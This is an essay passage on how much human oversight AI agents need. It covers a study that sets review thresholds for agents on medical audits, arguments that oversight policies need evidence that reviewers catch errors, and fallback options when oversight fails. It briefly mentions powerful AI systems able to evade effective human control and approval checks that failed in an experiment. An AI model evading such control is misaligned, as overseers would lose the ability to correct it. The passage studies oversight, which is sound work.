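*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing for AI systems, measures how much oversight an AI agent needs. It starts with a reliability target and works out how many of the agent's cases a person would have to review to meet it.

They used 750 medical audit cases. In each case, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. The agent's answer stood if its confidence reached a threshold. Otherwise the case went to human review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

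R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those cases that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that human reviewers get right.

The researchers used half of the cases to choose each agent's threshold. They picked the one that needed the least review to reach 81%, five points above the target of 76%, to allow for luck in the choice. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the estimate, at 95% confidence, was at least 76%.

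Of the 16 systems, 15 qualified, one of them only by sending every case to review. Two that were almost equally accurate on their own needed quite different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

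Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. When one of its correct answers was compared with one of its wrong answers, both picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 60%, and chance would give 50%. Based on the published figures, the half of cases in which Sonnet 5 was least confident contained about 70% of its errors. The hospital's imaginary ranking, which puts 80% of errors in the first 30% of scans, may therefore be optimistic if it relies on the AI's stated confidence.

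The main weakness is that no human reviewers took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, but acknowledge that the real rate could vary with the threshold because reviewers are meant to receive the harder cases. If reviewers got 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 wouldn't, as the last row of the table shows.

A target of 76% allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. No amount of review could raise reliability above 90%, because the researchers assumed that reviewers were at most 90% reliable. An organisation with a target above 90% would have to improve its reviewers as well as its AI.

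The method is still useful, because a company using it has to state what it expects of its reviewers. A hospital could replace the assumed 90% with its own rate, preferably measured on the difficult scans it would send for review.

### Ben Green's case for evidence first

These calculations assume somebody has measured the reviewers' hit rate. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments often skip this step. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. According to Crick's summary, many assume people can do oversight work that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies may also give false reassurance about flawed or controversial algorithms.

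Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public could then review the agency's case. The presence of a human reviewer would not justify adoption unless the agency could show that its oversight worked.

Experience since then mostly supports the worry. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, relying on the testers' approvals for safety would have failed most of the time.

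An agency can sometimes test human oversight of a system before it is allowed to use that system, so Green's demand is less circular than it seems. The hospital could test its radiologists on old scans with known answers before the AI affects any patient, and about 62 planted errors would give a rough estimate of the share they catch. A small town buying a benefits system may lack the records or specialists for such a test. In practice, it would need evidence from the vendor or other towns, which might not apply to its own staff.

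A second difficulty is deciding what to compare oversight with. If officials working without an algorithm make many mistakes, an algorithm with mediocre oversight could still be an improvement, and demanding excellent oversight would keep the worse system in place. The Swedish trial avoided this problem by comparing the whole arrangement with existing practice. It showed that more women had their cancers found, though not that a radiologist reliably catches the AI's mistakes. Green's requirement is easier to defend if agencies can meet it by showing that the whole arrangement improves on existing practice.

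Crootof and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they expect a person and a machine together to have the strengths of both, and overlook the new problems the combination creates. But Crootof and colleagues also value people in the loop for reasons other than accuracy, such as a defendant's claim to a hearing from a human judge. In such a case, an agency should have to provide a different kind of evidence, showing that the judge really listens and can change the outcome.

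Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that if overseers are fallible, institutions can build in checks on them, much as democracies do with officials. This is a good reason not to give up on oversight after one poor test of individual reviewers. Reviewers should still be tested, though, because checks on overseers can also become a formality.

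Green's principle seems right wherever a risky system is allowed because a human is present, but the amount of evidence required should depend on the stakes. Showing that people can retrieve messages from a junk folder doesn't require an experiment, but a state that intends to accuse people of fraud should know how many false accusations its reviewers let through.

### When no adequate oversight is possible

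Sometimes the test gives a bad result, or nobody can do the job in the time available. Adding another approval step is then unlikely to help. The organisation has several better options:

- It can restrict the system to cases where people can oversee it. The hospital might use the AI only during the day, or exclude patients who have recently had surgery.
- It can reduce what the system is allowed to do. An AI that only moves urgent scans up the list can delay a patient by mistake, but it can't send anyone home.
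- It can make decisions easier to reverse, for example by delaying a benefit cut until the person has had time to object.
- It can replace human checks with technical ones, such as fixed limits, if tests show that these work better.
- It can run the system without real-time oversight and say so, if good evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- It can decide not to use the system.

Delay and appeal work only if the affected person can recognise the mistake and survive the wait. Someone accused of fraud usually knows whether she worked in a given week, but a patient who can't read her scan can't challenge a missed bleed. In Michigan, some people never saw the questionnaires that gave them a chance to respond.

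Running a system without real-time oversight can be reasonable even when mistakes would be serious. Drivers accept this for a car's fuel injection because engineering and testing have made it reliable. An AI that reads scans would need similarly strong evidence that it is reliable on the scanners and patients of the hospital using it, not just good average results from another hospital.

Lawmakers can also ban a use for everyone. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a ban on developing or providing very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade effective human control. An organisation couldn't offset that risk by hiring more reviewers.

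Not using a system also has drawbacks. If the hospital has no radiologist on site at night, switching off the AI puts the scans back in order of arrival. The hospital could instead let the AI decide which scans justify waking the radiologist on call, and have a doctor read all the other scans before those patients go home.
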